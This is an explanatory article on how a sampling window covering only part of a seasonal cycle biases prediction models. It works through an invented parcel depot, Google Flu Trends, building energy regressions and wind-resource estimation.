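# Training data from part of a seasonal cycle: how short sampling windows bias models, and what validation splits and distribution-shift tests reveal

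## What does a short sample of a seasonal process leave out?

A seasonal process repeats at roughly regular intervals. Parcel volume peaks in December, hospitals fill in winter, electricity demand changes with the weather, and road traffic varies with the time of day. The people who run such operations often plan with machine-learning models, which are prediction rules that a computer fits to past records, called training data. A model might use the date and the expected number of parcels to predict the share that will arrive late. The sampling window is the period these data cover. It may be short because a company began logging data only last winter, or because it distrusts records older than its current software. If the window is shorter than the cycle, the model is fitted to only part of the cycle but used throughout it.

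A cycle is a repeating pattern. Its period is the time one repetition takes, and a phase is a position within the cycle. For example, mid-December is a phase of the yearly cycle, and 8 a.m. on Monday is a phase of the weekly cycle.

### Cycles, trends, breaks and noise

Some changes over time have nothing to do with a cycle. A trend is a slow movement that does not come back to where it started, such as the growth of online shopping. A one-off break is a sudden change with no calendar behind it, such as the opening of a second depot across town. Noise is the day-to-day scatter that remains after all of these. Bandara, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2021), in *MSTL*, a method for taking such series apart, write the observed value X as a sum:

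X = S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ + T + R

Each S is the contribution of one cycle, T is the trend and R is the remainder. The sum has no term for a one-off break, so a break ends up partly in the trend and partly in the remainder.

There are several S terms because most operations have several cycles at once. Half-hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, which Bandara and colleagues use as their example, has a daily cycle of 48 readings, a weekly cycle of 336 and, in a long enough record, a yearly cycle of 17,532. Two weeks of readings clearly show the daily and weekly cycles but cannot show the yearly one. The MSTL procedure therefore drops any cycle whose period is at least half the length of the series, so it estimates a yearly pattern only from more than two years of data. If volume climbs over a three-month record, for example, the cause could be the season, steady growth or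 a large new customer, and it is impossible to tell which from those three months alone.

Call-centre data can contain several overlapping cycles. *Workload forecasting for a call center* (Aldor-Noiman, Feigin and Mandelbaum, 2009) studies calls from private customers to an Israeli telecom company in 2004. From Monday to Thursday, calls peaked at about 2 p.m. and reached a higher peak at about 7 p.m. Friday, a half working day, had a different pattern, as did Sunday, the first day after the weekend closure. There were also four billing cycles, each for a different group of customers, and the company knew from experience that private customers called more when their bills arrived in the post. Another 22 days fitted none of these patterns. Seventeen were holidays, and nine of the 22 fell in April, when the holidays coincided with a one-off countrywide change of phone-number prefixes. The company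 forecast each week from the previous six weeks of data. That window includes six Mondays, a fair sample of the weekly cycle, but covers less than an eighth of a year.

Some seasonal peaks also shift from year to year. Easter Sunday fell on 20 April in 2025 and on 5 April in 2026, so the number of days from Easter is a better guide to an Easter peak than the calendar date. The mix of parcels a carrier handles changes with the season, as does their number. According to FreightWaves' *How DHL tackled mail and parcel boom during peak Easter season*, DHL expected a record 10.5 million parcels on 7 April 2026, just after the holiday, with garden furniture and awnings prominent among them and returns keeping volume up for a while afterwards.

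The Christmas peak is larger still. At the start of December 2026, DHL sorted about 13 million parcels in Germany within 24 hours, 73% more than the year's working-day average of 7.5 million, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Folgen des «Black Friday»*. For the same week a year earlier, DHL's *Black Friday week 2025* (2025) gave 12.4 million, against 6.7 million on a normal day. If the two baselines measure the same thing, normal daily volume grew by about 12% in a year, a trend separate from the seasonal surge in December. In the United States, The Boston Sun's *Postal service prepped to deliver for 2026 holiday season* (2026) puts the rise in mail and packages between 1 October and 31 December at about 40%.

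### An invented parcel depot

In an invented example, a parcel depot delivers 2% of its parcels late on any day with up to 12,000 parcels. Above 12,000, the sorting line and the vans are full, and the late share rises by 1 percentage point for each further 500 parcels. The depot's analysts train a model for year-round use on records from February to April, when daily volume is 8,000 to 11,000 parcels. In December, daily volume is 13,000 to 17,000 parcels and averages 15,000.

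| Parcels a day | Late share | Where it occurs in the invented depot |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 to 11,000 | 2% | every day of the training window |
| 12,000 | 2% | the point from which lateness rises; outside the window |
| 13,000 | 4% | quietest December day |
| 15,000 | 8% | average December day |
| 17,000 | 12% | busiest December day |

December's volume is always above 12,000, where the late share rises linearly with volume, so applying the rule to the month's average volume gives the average late share over its days: 2 + 3,000/500 = 8%.

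Real carriers have had similar percentages of late deliveries. FreightWaves' *Large parcel carriers improved on-time delivery during 2025 peak season* reports figures from ShipMatrix, a consulting firm for parcel shippers. They imply that in December 2025 about 2.8% of deliveries were late at UPS, 4.7% at FedEx Express and 5.9% at the US Postal Service, down from 9.6% a year earlier. ShipMatrix's count is lenient because it excludes delays from weather and other causes beyond the carriers' control.

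### The year as a weighted average

Divide the year into twelve phases, the months, and number them k = 1 to 12. Each month has its own distribution Pₖ(x, y), that is, its own probabilities for every combination of inputs x and output y. In the depot, x is the day's volume and y is whether a parcel is late. The distribution for the whole year is a weighted average of the twelve:

P(x, y) = π₁P₁(x, y) + π₂P₂(x, y) + … + π₁₂P₁₂(x, y)

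The weight πₖ is the share of the year's cases that fall in month k, and the weights add up to 1. If a case is a day, each weight is about 1/12. If a case is a parcel, December weighs more than February, because more parcels pass through. A sampling window produces the same kind of average with other weights:

Q(x, y) = w₁P₁(x, y) + w₂P₂(x, y) + … + w₁₂P₁₂(x, y)

The distortion, Q − P, is the sum of (wₖ − πₖ)Pₖ over all months. For the invented depot, counting in days, wₖ is about 1/3 for each of February, March and April, roughly four times what it should be, and zero for the other nine months.

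The harm depends on how the missing months differ from the sampled ones. If days in May look like days in April, giving May zero weight does no harm. December's inputs, however, occur in none of the sampled months. This is a support gap, a region of inputs that occurs in use but never in the training data. For the invented depot in December, the gap runs from 13,000 to 17,000 parcels a day. An analyst can in principle correct wrong weights by counting some records two or four times, but this cannot fill the gap, because the file has no days of 15,000 parcels to count. A model's predictions there come from its own form, with no data to support them.

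Coverage, the share of the cycle that a window contains, can be measured by phase or by the variable that drives lateness, which here is parcel volume. The depot's window covers three of the twelve months, or a quarter of the phases. It spans 3,000 parcels of the 9,000-parcel range between 8,000 and 17,000, or a third. The two measures can differ much more than this. One quiet week in February and one busy week in December make up less than 4% of the year but could span most of the range of volume. A nine-month window that stops at the end of September covers three quarters of the phases but misses the only ones in which the depot is overloaded.

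Collecting more records from the same window does not close the gap. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) assign a distribution to every moment in time and show that data from a window follow the average of those distributions over that window. More records bring the file closer to that average, which is Q, and no closer to P. In the invented depot, about 9,500 parcels a day for 89 days make some 845,000 records. If parcels were late independently of one another, the standard error of the late share (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be about 0.015 percentage points around 2%. Ten times as many records from the same days, say from finer logging, would cut it to about 0.005, but the late share would still be 6 points below December's 8%. In practice, parcels on the same day share the same weather and staff, so the 845,000 records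 carry less information than the same number of independent records would. The file also covers only part of one yearly cycle.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

When the data in use differ from the training data, the difference can lie in several places. A joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, and P(x | y) is the probability of the inputs given the outcome.

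In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x) stays the same. The invented depot is an example. It handles more parcels in December, but the relationship between volume and lateness is the same all year. The sampling window contains no days busy enough for lateness to rise with volume.

In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes, P(y), changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) give seasonal variation in disease as their example in *dashi*, a software library for describing shifts in health data. More patients have influenza in January than in July, but those who have it show the same symptoms in either month. A diagnostic model can still go wrong, because it infers disease from symptoms, and the probability of disease given the symptoms depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a certain combination of fever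 and cough is ten times as common among influenza patients as among other patients. A patient with that combination has about a 9% chance of having influenza when 1% of patients have it, and about a 71% chance when 20% do.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so that the same inputs lead to a different output. On-time ratings for parcel delivery are a seasonal example. According to FreightWaves, ShipMatrix allows ground deliveries one extra day during the Christmas peak, on the assumption that customers then care only about delivery before the holiday. A ground parcel that arrives one day after the promised date therefore counts as on time during the peak but late during the rest of the year.

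Researchers use these names differently. Covariate shift is also called "virtual drift" and concept shift "real drift", while many authors, including Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, use "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y). Authors also disagree on what has to stay fixed. Fernández-Narro and colleagues require a constant P(x | y) for label shift, whereas *Drift Happens* (2026) defines it as any change in P(y). The invented depot has label shift under the looser definition, because the late share rises from 2% to 8%, but not under the strict one, because P(x | y) changes too. Late parcels in the window travelled on days of at most 11,000 parcels, while late parcels in December travelled on days of at least 13,000. Webb and colleagues keep the broad definitions and add the word "pure" when only one part changes. That seems sensible for seasonal data,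 since the categories can overlap, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes of drift in general. The same paper notes that a change in P(x) can be detected from inputs alone, for instance with a two-sample test (a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution), while detecting a change in P(y | x) typically requires the outcomes.

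The kind of shift also depends on which inputs the model has. Suppose the depot had recorded each parcel's weight and destination but not the day's volume. A 2-kilogram parcel to the same street would then have a 2% chance of being late in March and an 8% chance on an average day in December, which is concept shift. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) note more generally in *Learning under Concept Drift* that hidden variables may cause such changes. In a seasonal process, a missing input can therefore make a stable relation seem to change with the calendar.

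### A season that returns

In a seasonal shift, unlike a permanent one, the old conditions return. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) writes this as C(t₁) = C(t₃) ≠ C(t₂) for three successive times, where C is the distribution at a given time. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) gives the example of public transport, which alternates between workday and weekend conditions every week. Webb and colleagues call the drift cyclical when conditions return in a fixed order, as the four seasons do, and note that a fixed period makes much of the change predictable. A stock-market crash has no such period. They also describe very short episodes, such as the Cyber Monday sales, which replace the usual pattern for only a day. A model that adapts to such a day may be wrong on the next.

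After a permanent change, such as a new tax law, older records are misleading, and a model should adapt to the new conditions quickly. When the change is recurring, Lu and colleagues write, the task is to find the best-matching earlier conditions and reuse them. Methods that favour recent data instead give those earlier records less weight. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) analyses summaries in which the weight of old records fades exponentially, and finds that a returning season enters them as if it were new. With a half-life of 30 days, records from the end of one December keep about 0.04% of their weight by the start of the next.

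No season repeats exactly, because the underlying trend changes. Rhein-Zeitung reports that DHL's 13 million parcels in December 2026 broke the previous year's record of about 12.8 million, so even a file that included the earlier peak would have fallen slightly short of the new one. The shortfall is much larger for the invented depot, where the busiest day in the file had 11,000 parcels and the quietest day of December has 13,000.

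## How does a narrow window bias a model?

A model trained on only part of a cycle becomes biased towards that part. Ding, Niu and colleagues (2020) call this "block bias" in *Distributed Optimization over Block-Cyclic Data*, where the blocks are parts of a cycle, such as day and night. Their paper is about federated learning, in which many phones or companies train one model together without pooling their records. They tested the idea only on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, so their results don't measure the bias in a real seasonal process. The bias can arise in at least five ways, which produce errors of different shapes and very different sizes.

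### Predictions outside the sampled range

In the invented depot's file for February to April, the late share is about 2% at every volume, so a straight line fitted to the data is flat. A decision tree groups records by yes-or-no questions about the inputs and predicts each group's average outcome, but here no question about volume separates high late shares from low ones. Both models therefore predict 2% for an average December day, when the true share is 8%, and for the busiest day, when it is 12%.

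The usual error bars do not reflect this bias, because they are calculated on the assumption that the straight line still holds at 15,000 parcels. Suppose that the late share varies by about 0.5 percentage points from day to day for reasons unrelated to volume, and that the 89 days in the file are spread evenly between 8,000 and 11,000 parcels. The line's prediction for 15,000 parcels then has a standard error of about 0.34 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3% to 2.7%.

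If the analysts instead train on December and use the model in spring, the two types of model give different predictions. A line fitted to December keeps falling by 1 point for every 500 fewer parcels, so at 10,000 parcels it predicts 2 − 2,000/500 = −2%, which is impossible.

| Training data | Parcels on the day of use | Straight line | Decision tree | True late share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to April | 15,000 | 2% | 2% | 8% |
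| February to April | 17,000 | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| December | 10,000 | −2% | about 4% | 2% |
| December | 8,000 | −6% | about 4% | 2% |

The tree's predictions go flat because all its dividing points lie between values in the training data. If the lowest one is at 13,200 parcels, every day below that, whether it has 13,100 parcels or 8,000, goes into the same group and gets that group's average of about 4%. If the lowest group reached up to 14,000 parcels, the average would be nearer 5%. A random forest averages many such trees and a boosted model adds them up, so their predictions also stop changing with volume at the edge of the data, whereas the line applies the same slope everywhere.

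Outside the range of the training data, a nearest-neighbour model averages the most similar training records, so its predictions level off like the tree's. Neural networks made of ReLU units, which output zero up to some point and then rise linearly, eventually extrapolate in a straight line. Logistic regression fits a curve that stays between 0% and 100%. A logistic curve through 4% at 13,000 parcels and 12% at 17,000 gives 1.7% at 10,000 parcels, which is close to the true 2%. The match is a coincidence, because the curve keeps falling, to 0.9% at 8,000 parcels, while the true share stays at 2%.

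Comparing different types of model can therefore reveal a problem but can't rule one out. The December-trained line and tree differ by 6 points at 10,000 parcels, which is a good reason to distrust both. The spring-trained line and tree make identical predictions for December, but both are 6 points too low on an average day.

### A season that looks like a trend

Extrapolation over time has a version of the same problem. Suppose that volume follows a sine wave with no growth at all, and that the sampling window runs from a trough to the next peak, half a cycle later. Write the wave as y = sin θ, where θ is the phase measured from the middle of the rise, so that the window runs from −π/2 to π/2. One unit of y is the amplitude, the distance from the average to the peak. By symmetry the best-fitting line passes through the middle of the window, and least squares gives its slope:

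b = ∫θ sin θ dθ ÷ ∫θ² dθ = 2 ÷ (π³/12) = 24/π³ ≈ 0.774

R squared, the share of the variation that the line explains, is

R² = b² ∫θ² dθ ÷ ∫sin² θ dθ = (48/π³) ÷ (π/2) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986

Suppose a process follows the wave sin θ, and the training window covers only its rise from trough to peak, from θ = −π/2 to π/2. The least-squares line through this window has slope 24/π³ and explains 98.6% of the variation, although the process has no long-term trend. Half a cycle after the window closes, at θ = 3π/2, the line has reached 36/π² ≈ 3.65, while the wave has returned to its trough at −1. The error is about 4.6 times the wave's amplitude, compared with at most 0.22 times within the window. For a parcel volume that swings 3,000 either side of its average, the forecast for the next trough would be about 14,000 parcels too high.

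Shortening the window makes the line fit even better. R² is 99.9% for a quarter of a cycle centred on the middle of the rise, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. A good fit on a short window is therefore not evidence of growth. Noise in real records lowers R² but leaves the slope about the same on average.

A window that covers a full cycle can still bias the fitted trend, depending on where it starts. If it runs from trough to trough, the rise and fall cancel and the fitted slope is zero. If it runs from the middle of one rise to the middle of the next, the peak comes early and the trough late, so the fitted line slopes downwards and explains 6/π², or 61%, of the variation. Over n full cycles from the same starting point, R² is 6/(π²n²), which is 15% for two cycles and 7% for three.

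A model can also mistake growth for seasonality. Suppose the invented depot has no season but grows by 1% a month, and a model with a separate average for each month is trained on one calendar year. December's average is then 12% above January's, and the model treats the difference as seasonal. It predicts a return to the old January level after New Year, which is about 11% too low. As with a three-month record, the data are not enough to separate growth from seasonality.

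### A seasonal cause missing from the inputs

A missing seasonal input can mislead a model even at volumes it has seen many times. Suppose the true relation is

y = α + βx + γz + noise

where x is an input the model has and z is a cause it lacks. A regression of y on x alone has, in a large sample, the slope

β + γδ, where δ = Cov(x, z) ÷ Var(x)

Here δ is the average change in z when x rises by one unit. The extra term γδ is the omitted-variable bias. Both β and γ may be constant all year, but δ depends on how x and z move together in the sampling window.

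The invented depot uses 500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a day, plus 50 for each 1,000 parcels and 40 for each degree that the outdoor temperature falls below 15 °C. The analysts record parcel volume but not temperature. Volume grows from February to April as the weather warms, and also from September to November as the weather cools.

| | February to April | September to November |
|---|---|---|
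| Daily parcels, start to end | 8,000 to 11,000 | 9,000 to 12,000 |
| Degrees below 15 °C, start to end | 12 to 6 | 2 to 8 |
| δ, in degrees per 1,000 parcels | −2 | +2 |
| Fitted slope, in kWh per 1,000 parcels | 50 − 80 = −30 | 50 + 80 = +130 |

The true effect of 1,000 extra parcels is an increase of 50 kWh in both seasons, but the spring model estimates a decrease of 30 kWh and the autumn model an increase of 130 kWh. On a December day with 15,000 parcels and an outside temperature of 3 °C, the depot uses 1,730 kWh, while the spring model predicts 1,170 kWh, about a third too low. The same model would predict well the following spring if volume and temperature again moved together in the same way. A test on spring data doesn't reveal the bias because a model with a biased coefficient can still predict well as long as δ stays the same.

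Adding temperature to the inputs may not fix the bias, because a narrow window may contain too little information to estimate its effect. In the table, volume and temperature are perfectly correlated within each season, so a regression on one season alone cannot separate their effects. If the correlation were 0.95, a regression could separate them, but the standard error of each coefficient would be about 3.2 times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs. A few days on which the two diverge, such as a cold week in April, would help more than a thousand extra readings in which they move together.

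Flexible models do not necessarily learn the seasonal cycle by themselves. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, examined neural networks trained on tables of records collected over time. Periodic patterns and trends were clear in the raw data but faded in the networks' internal representations, the intermediate numbers from which a network computes its prediction. Cai and Ye judged this by visual inspection, but the finding gains some support from the improvement in predictions when they gave the networks explicit periodic terms.

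### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, is the best-known model suspected of this kind of seasonal confusion. It used Google searches to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for influenza-like illness, a week or two before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its own figure. To build it, Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC figures, one for each of 128 weeks in nine regions, and kept the 45 terms that fitted best. Those weeks came from only four influenza seasons, and summers were missing from the fit because the CDC supplied no figures for the rest of the year.

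Many searches rise every winter for reasons unrelated to illness. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) give the example of searches about high school basketball, whose US season coincides with flu season. In the formula above, such a term has a β of zero, but its fitted slope is γδ, because both basketball searches and flu depend on the time of year. The engineers removed such terms by hand. Lazer and colleagues describe the first version as "part flu detector, part winter detector" and argue that other such terms were likely to remain because there were so many candidates and so few data points.

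A new H1N1 virus tested that description in spring 2009, when it spread across the country outside the usual winter season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a paper by Google and CDC staff, compares the original model with a version refitted in September 2009. The original model's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the CDC's figures before the pandemic, but 0.29 from the end of March to the start of August 2009. The refitted model reached 0.95 for the same months, but its training data included them, so that figure doesn't show that it could have predicted the outbreak. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) calculates how far illness rose above its normal seasonal baseline in that first wave. The original model's estimates showed 3% of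 the excess in the CDC's data, but the paper reports a much closer match in the timing of the wave, with an R² of 0.91. Both papers found the estimates far too low, but they differ on whether the estimates followed the wave's rise and fall.

The searches in the model offer a clue to the reason for the error. By search volume, 48% of the original model was searches about complications of influenza, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, or about their symptoms, and only 8% was searches about symptoms of influenza itself. In the refitted model, the shares were 17% and 69%. During the pandemic, people made fewer searches about complications than the earlier relation implied. Cook and colleagues suggest that people ill in summer may use different words from people ill in winter, and that patients' readiness to see a doctor changed during the outbreak, which would have affected the CDC's figures. Katsikopoulos,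 Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, attribute the error to training on years in which influenza was high in winter and low in summer. That explanation fits the evidence, but the virus and the season changed together, so their effects cannot be separated using one outbreak.

The refitted model then erred in the opposite direction, overestimating influenza-like illness in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. According to Copeland, Romano and colleagues in *Google Disease Trends*, it estimated that influenza-like illness accounted for 10.56% of visits in the week of 13 January 2013, when the CDC's figure was 4.52%. The model also placed that winter's peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*.

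Google's team blamed this second failure on news coverage, which it thought had led healthy people to search for influenza. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, doubt this because the coverage was probably no heavier than during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the pandemic of 2009, and the estimate was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012. They think changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In 2011 it began suggesting further search terms to users, and in early 2012 it began returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. If so, the failure was largely a concept shift unrelated to the season, since the same amount of illness now led to more searches.

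Even so, Lazer and colleagues found that the size and direction of the errors varied with the time of year, which means the calendar held information the model was not using. The mean absolute error, or average size of the miss, was 0.49 percentage points of doctor visits for Google Flu Trends and 0.31 for a model that used only the CDC's figures from earlier weeks and the week of the year. Combining the two sources reduced it to 0.23. The combined model also corrected for Google's recent errors, so the comparison does not isolate what the calendar contributed.

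Training on a longer period only partly corrected the overestimate. When Copeland and colleagues refitted the same model to data from 2003 to 2012 in retrospective tests, its January 2013 estimate fell from 10.56% to 8.21%, removing about 39% of the error. Elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients to limit overfitting, brought it to 5.82%. After Google adopted similar changes, the estimate for the 2013–14 peak was still about 30% too high. Lazer and colleagues could not test that winter's errors for seasonality because a single season is too short.

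Later research partly defended Google Flu Trends. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that it should be compared with the CDC's preliminary figures, which were all that officials had at the time. Its mean squared error, a measure that gives large misses extra weight, was about 2.5 times that of the preliminary figures excluding the 2012–13 season, and 33 times within that season. A correction based on the previous three weeks of data cut its error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. Other groups continued to use search data but changed the model. Santillana and colleagues (2014) reselected the search terms automatically and updated the model each week, and Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, combined searches with recent influenza figures. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues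 (2014), in *Twitter*, a reply to Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze, agreed that such problems are not inherent in big data.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that repeating the CDC's latest weekly figure gave a mean absolute error of 0.20 points from 2007 to 2015, against 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. Repeating the figure for the same week of the previous year gave 0.73. Influenza returns every winter, but the height and timing of its peak vary so much that a model relying on the calendar alone would have done worse than Google Flu Trends.

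### Cycles hidden by the spacing of readings

A long sampling window can still cover a cycle badly if its readings are far apart. Suppose the invented depot audits its volume every 30 days. Thirty days are four weeks and two days, so an audit on a Monday is followed by one on a Wednesday, then a Friday, and so on. The weekly cycle completes 30/7 = 4 + 2/7 turns between audits. The four whole turns don't affect the readings, so the cycle appears to advance only 2/7 of a turn per audit and to repeat every 3.5 audits, or 105 days. This false slow cycle, which appears when readings are too far apart to follow a fast one, is called aliasing.

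A cycle with a period of p days, sampled every s days, appears with a frequency of |1/p − k/s|, where k is the whole number nearest to s/p. For the depot, this is |1/7 − 4/30| = 1/105 per day. A small change in the sampling interval can change this frequency a lot.

| Days between readings | Apparent period of a weekly cycle |
|---|---|
| 7 or 28 | none: the cycle vanishes |
| 29 | 203 days |
| 30 | 105 days |
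| 31 | about 72 days |

Readings taken every 7 or 28 days all fall on the same weekday, so the weekly cycle becomes a constant error. If Mondays are 15% busier than the average day, data collected only on Mondays overstate the daily average by 15%, however many years they cover. The daily cycle causes the same kind of error when a city counts its traffic only at 8 a.m.

A false cycle causes errors when a model trained on the sparse readings makes daily forecasts. A slow wave with the right amplitude but the wrong period sometimes peaks when the real weekly cycle is at its trough, which makes the forecast wrong by twice the amplitude. More years of audits every 30 days would only show the same 105-day pattern. Identifying a cycle without aliasing requires readings less than half a period apart, or less than 3.5 days for a weekly cycle.

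### Limits and scales set from the window

Some of the bias enters before any model is fitted. Analysts commonly rescale inputs using the smallest and largest values in the training file. For the invented depot, 8,000 parcels becomes 0 and 11,000 becomes 1, so an average December day becomes 2.33 and the busiest becomes 3. If the software caps scaled values at 1, as some does to guard against faulty readings, every December day gets the same value as the busiest day of spring. Even a model with the correct rule for high volumes would then predict 2% for the whole month.

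Outlier filters can make the gap permanent. If spring volumes are spread evenly over their range, the mean is 9,500 parcels a day and the standard deviation is about 866. A common rule is to discard days more than three standard deviations from the mean, including any above about 12,100 parcels. Every December day exceeds that limit. A depot that applies it to new data will discard its December records, and next year's file will again contain no peak.

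The limit may apply to how long a surge lasts as well as how large it is. Google's system compared new search counts with past variation and removed surges that looked unrelated to illness. According to Copeland and colleagues, its engineers knew that most surges caused by news lasted three to seven days and designed the filter for surges of that length. In 2012–13 searches stayed high for a whole season, and the filter did not remove them.

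Decision thresholds have the same weakness. Suppose the depot's manager wants extra drivers on the busiest 5% of days and uses the spring file to set the cut-off at 10,850 parcels. In December the rule selects all 31 days, so it no longer distinguishes the busiest ones. A classifier's cut-off can go wrong in a similar way when the outcome becomes more common, though a known formula can correct for a change in outcome frequency alone.

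### Recognising the mechanism from the errors

An average over the whole year may hide this bias. From March to December 2009, the original Google Flu Trends model had a correlation of 0.91 with the CDC's figures, even though the correlation was only 0.29 in the first wave, because the much larger autumn wave dominated the calculation. It is better to plot the errors (prediction minus outcome) against the date and then against each input.

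| Mechanism | Pattern in the errors | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Support gap | Small up to a certain input value, then growing beyond it; tree-based predictions identical beyond it | Mark the training range on the plot of errors against that input |
| Season taken for trend | The same sign for months, and larger with time since training | Remove the trend term and see whether errors half a cycle later shrink |
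| Missing seasonal cause | Varying with the calendar at input values common in the training data | Fit each season separately and compare the coefficients |
| Aliasing | Repeating by weekday or hour | Change the spacing of readings: a false cycle changes its period, a real one does not |
| Fixed limits and scales | A sudden jump at one value, or many inputs at the cap | Recompute the limits with data from another season |

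Several mechanisms may act together, and the plots can separate some of them. Plotting the spring-trained depot model's errors against date shows only that they are large in December. Plotted against volume, the errors are zero up to 12,000 parcels, then fall in a straight line to −10 points at 17,000. That pattern points to the support gap, because a missing seasonal cause would also have produced errors on December days with ordinary volumes. But the invented depot has no such days, so the effect of volume can be hard to tell apart from an effect of December itself.

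Most of these checks need outcomes from the missing part of the cycle, which an analyst in April does not yet have. The analyst can still compare the planned December volumes with the largest volume in the file, and run them through the scaling and the outlier filter to see whether either step clips or removes them.

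## How large is the error in measured cases, and how long must the window be?

Researchers can measure the bias directly when a record covers the whole cycle. They train a model on a short stretch of the record, predict the full period and compare the prediction with what happened. They repeat this from many start dates to see how much the error depends on the season. Most of these experiments come from building energy and wind power, where a full year of measurement is expensive and delays the project.

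### Annual energy use from one month of data

When an owner insulates a building or replaces its cooling plant, engineers use a regression to estimate the energy saved. They fit it to energy use before the work, predict what the unaltered building would have consumed afterwards, and subtract the actual consumption. Any bias in the prediction shifts the estimated saving by the same amount.

*Bias in predicting annual energy use in commercial buildings with regression models* (Katipamula, Reddy and Claridge, 1995) tested regressions on data from large commercial buildings in Texas. Models trained on a single month predicted annual energy use with a mean bias that ranged from +40% to −15%. Suppose a renovation cuts consumption by 15%. The saving would appear to be 39% (1 − 0.85/1.40) if the model's prediction were 40% too high, and zero if it were 15% too low.

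Katipamula and colleagues attribute the errors to seasonal changes in dry-bulb temperature (the ordinary air temperature) and dew-point temperature (the point at which moisture in the air starts to condense, which rises with humidity). Air conditioning uses energy to cool and dry air, and a single month contains only a narrow range of heat and humidity. The researchers consider the regressions accurate and reliable with more than six months of data.

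A shorter window was enough for a heated building in Daejeon, South Korea. A straight-line model of daily heating energy against outdoor temperature could miss the annual total by over 100% when fitted to one day of data and by over 30% when fitted to one week, but came within 6% with three months or more. Heating may be easier to predict from a short window than cooling in a humid climate, because it depends less on moisture and stops in warm weather, so a few cold months can cover most of the relevant conditions. One building is too few to establish how often three months would be enough.

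### Two similar methods with opposite errors

A wind turbine runs for decades, but few developers measure the wind at a site for much more than a year. Developers estimate the long-term wind with a procedure called measure-correlate-predict. They fit a regression that predicts the short record of wind speed at the site from a long reference series, using the hours that both cover. They then apply the regression to the whole reference series. The reference can be a nearby weather station or a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining a computer model with old observations. Other fields could also use a long reference series this way, but the method depends on the relation between site and reference staying the same in every season.

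Basse, Callies and colleagues (2021), in *Seasonal effects in the long-term correction of short-term wind measurements*, tested the procedure with 90 days of measurements. They used six reanalyses and one year of hourly wind speeds from each of 18 German sites, recorded 100 to 140 metres above the ground. They moved the 90-day window through the year in steps of three days, joining the end of the record to its beginning, which gave 122 windows per site. They predicted the whole year from each window.

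Basse and colleagues compared two linear methods. Let s and t be the standard deviations of the site's and the reference's wind speeds in the window, and let r be the correlation between the two. Ordinary linear regression has the slope r·s/t. Its predictions vary less than the real wind, so they added random scatter to them, which leaves the mean unchanged. The variance-ratio method uses the slope s/t, which makes the predictions vary as much as the measurements. Both lines pass through the point given by the two mean wind speeds in the window.

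Despite this similarity, the methods mostly erred in opposite directions. After summer measurements, the variance-ratio method overestimated the annual mean wind speed, while linear regression usually underestimated it. After winter measurements, the signs were reversed. The reason follows from a short calculation. Write u for the site's mean wind speed in the window and U for its mean over the year, with v and V for the same two means in the reference series. A line with slope b through the point (v, u) predicts an annual mean of u + b(V − v). The error is therefore

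(u − U) − b(v − V)

The three causes of bias that Basse and colleagues identify all appear in this expression. The term u − U measures how unrepresentative the window was at the site. The term v − V measures the same thing for the reference, so the error also depends on how well the reference reproduces the site's seasonal swing. The slope b determines how much of v − V the method subtracts.

All six reanalyses exaggerated the seasonal cycle in wind speed, overestimating it in winter and underestimating it in summer. Suppose a site and its reference both average 6.0 metres per second over the year, but the reference varies seasonally by 1.0 metre per second either side of that average and the site by only 0.8. Suppose also that s/t is 1 and r is 0.7.

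| Window | Site mean | Reference mean | Annual mean from variance ratio (b = 1) | Annual mean from regression (b = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.2 (3.3% too high) | 5.9 (1.7% too low) |
| Winter | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.8 (3.3% too low) | 6.1 (1.7% too high) |

The variance-ratio method uses a slope of 1, so it carries over all of the reference's exaggerated swing and corrects too much. Regression uses a slope of 0.7 and corrects too little. A slope of exactly 0.8 would remove the bias, even though the reference would still exaggerate the swing by the same amount.

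Something close to this happened with ERA5, a widely used global reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It also exaggerated the seasonal variation in wind, but its regression slopes were relatively high, so the two errors nearly cancelled. It was the only reanalysis for which regression on summer measurements slightly overestimated the wind. With the variance-ratio method, whose slopes were higher still, ERA5 had the largest seasonal bias of the six, so judging its quality by either method alone would have been misleading.

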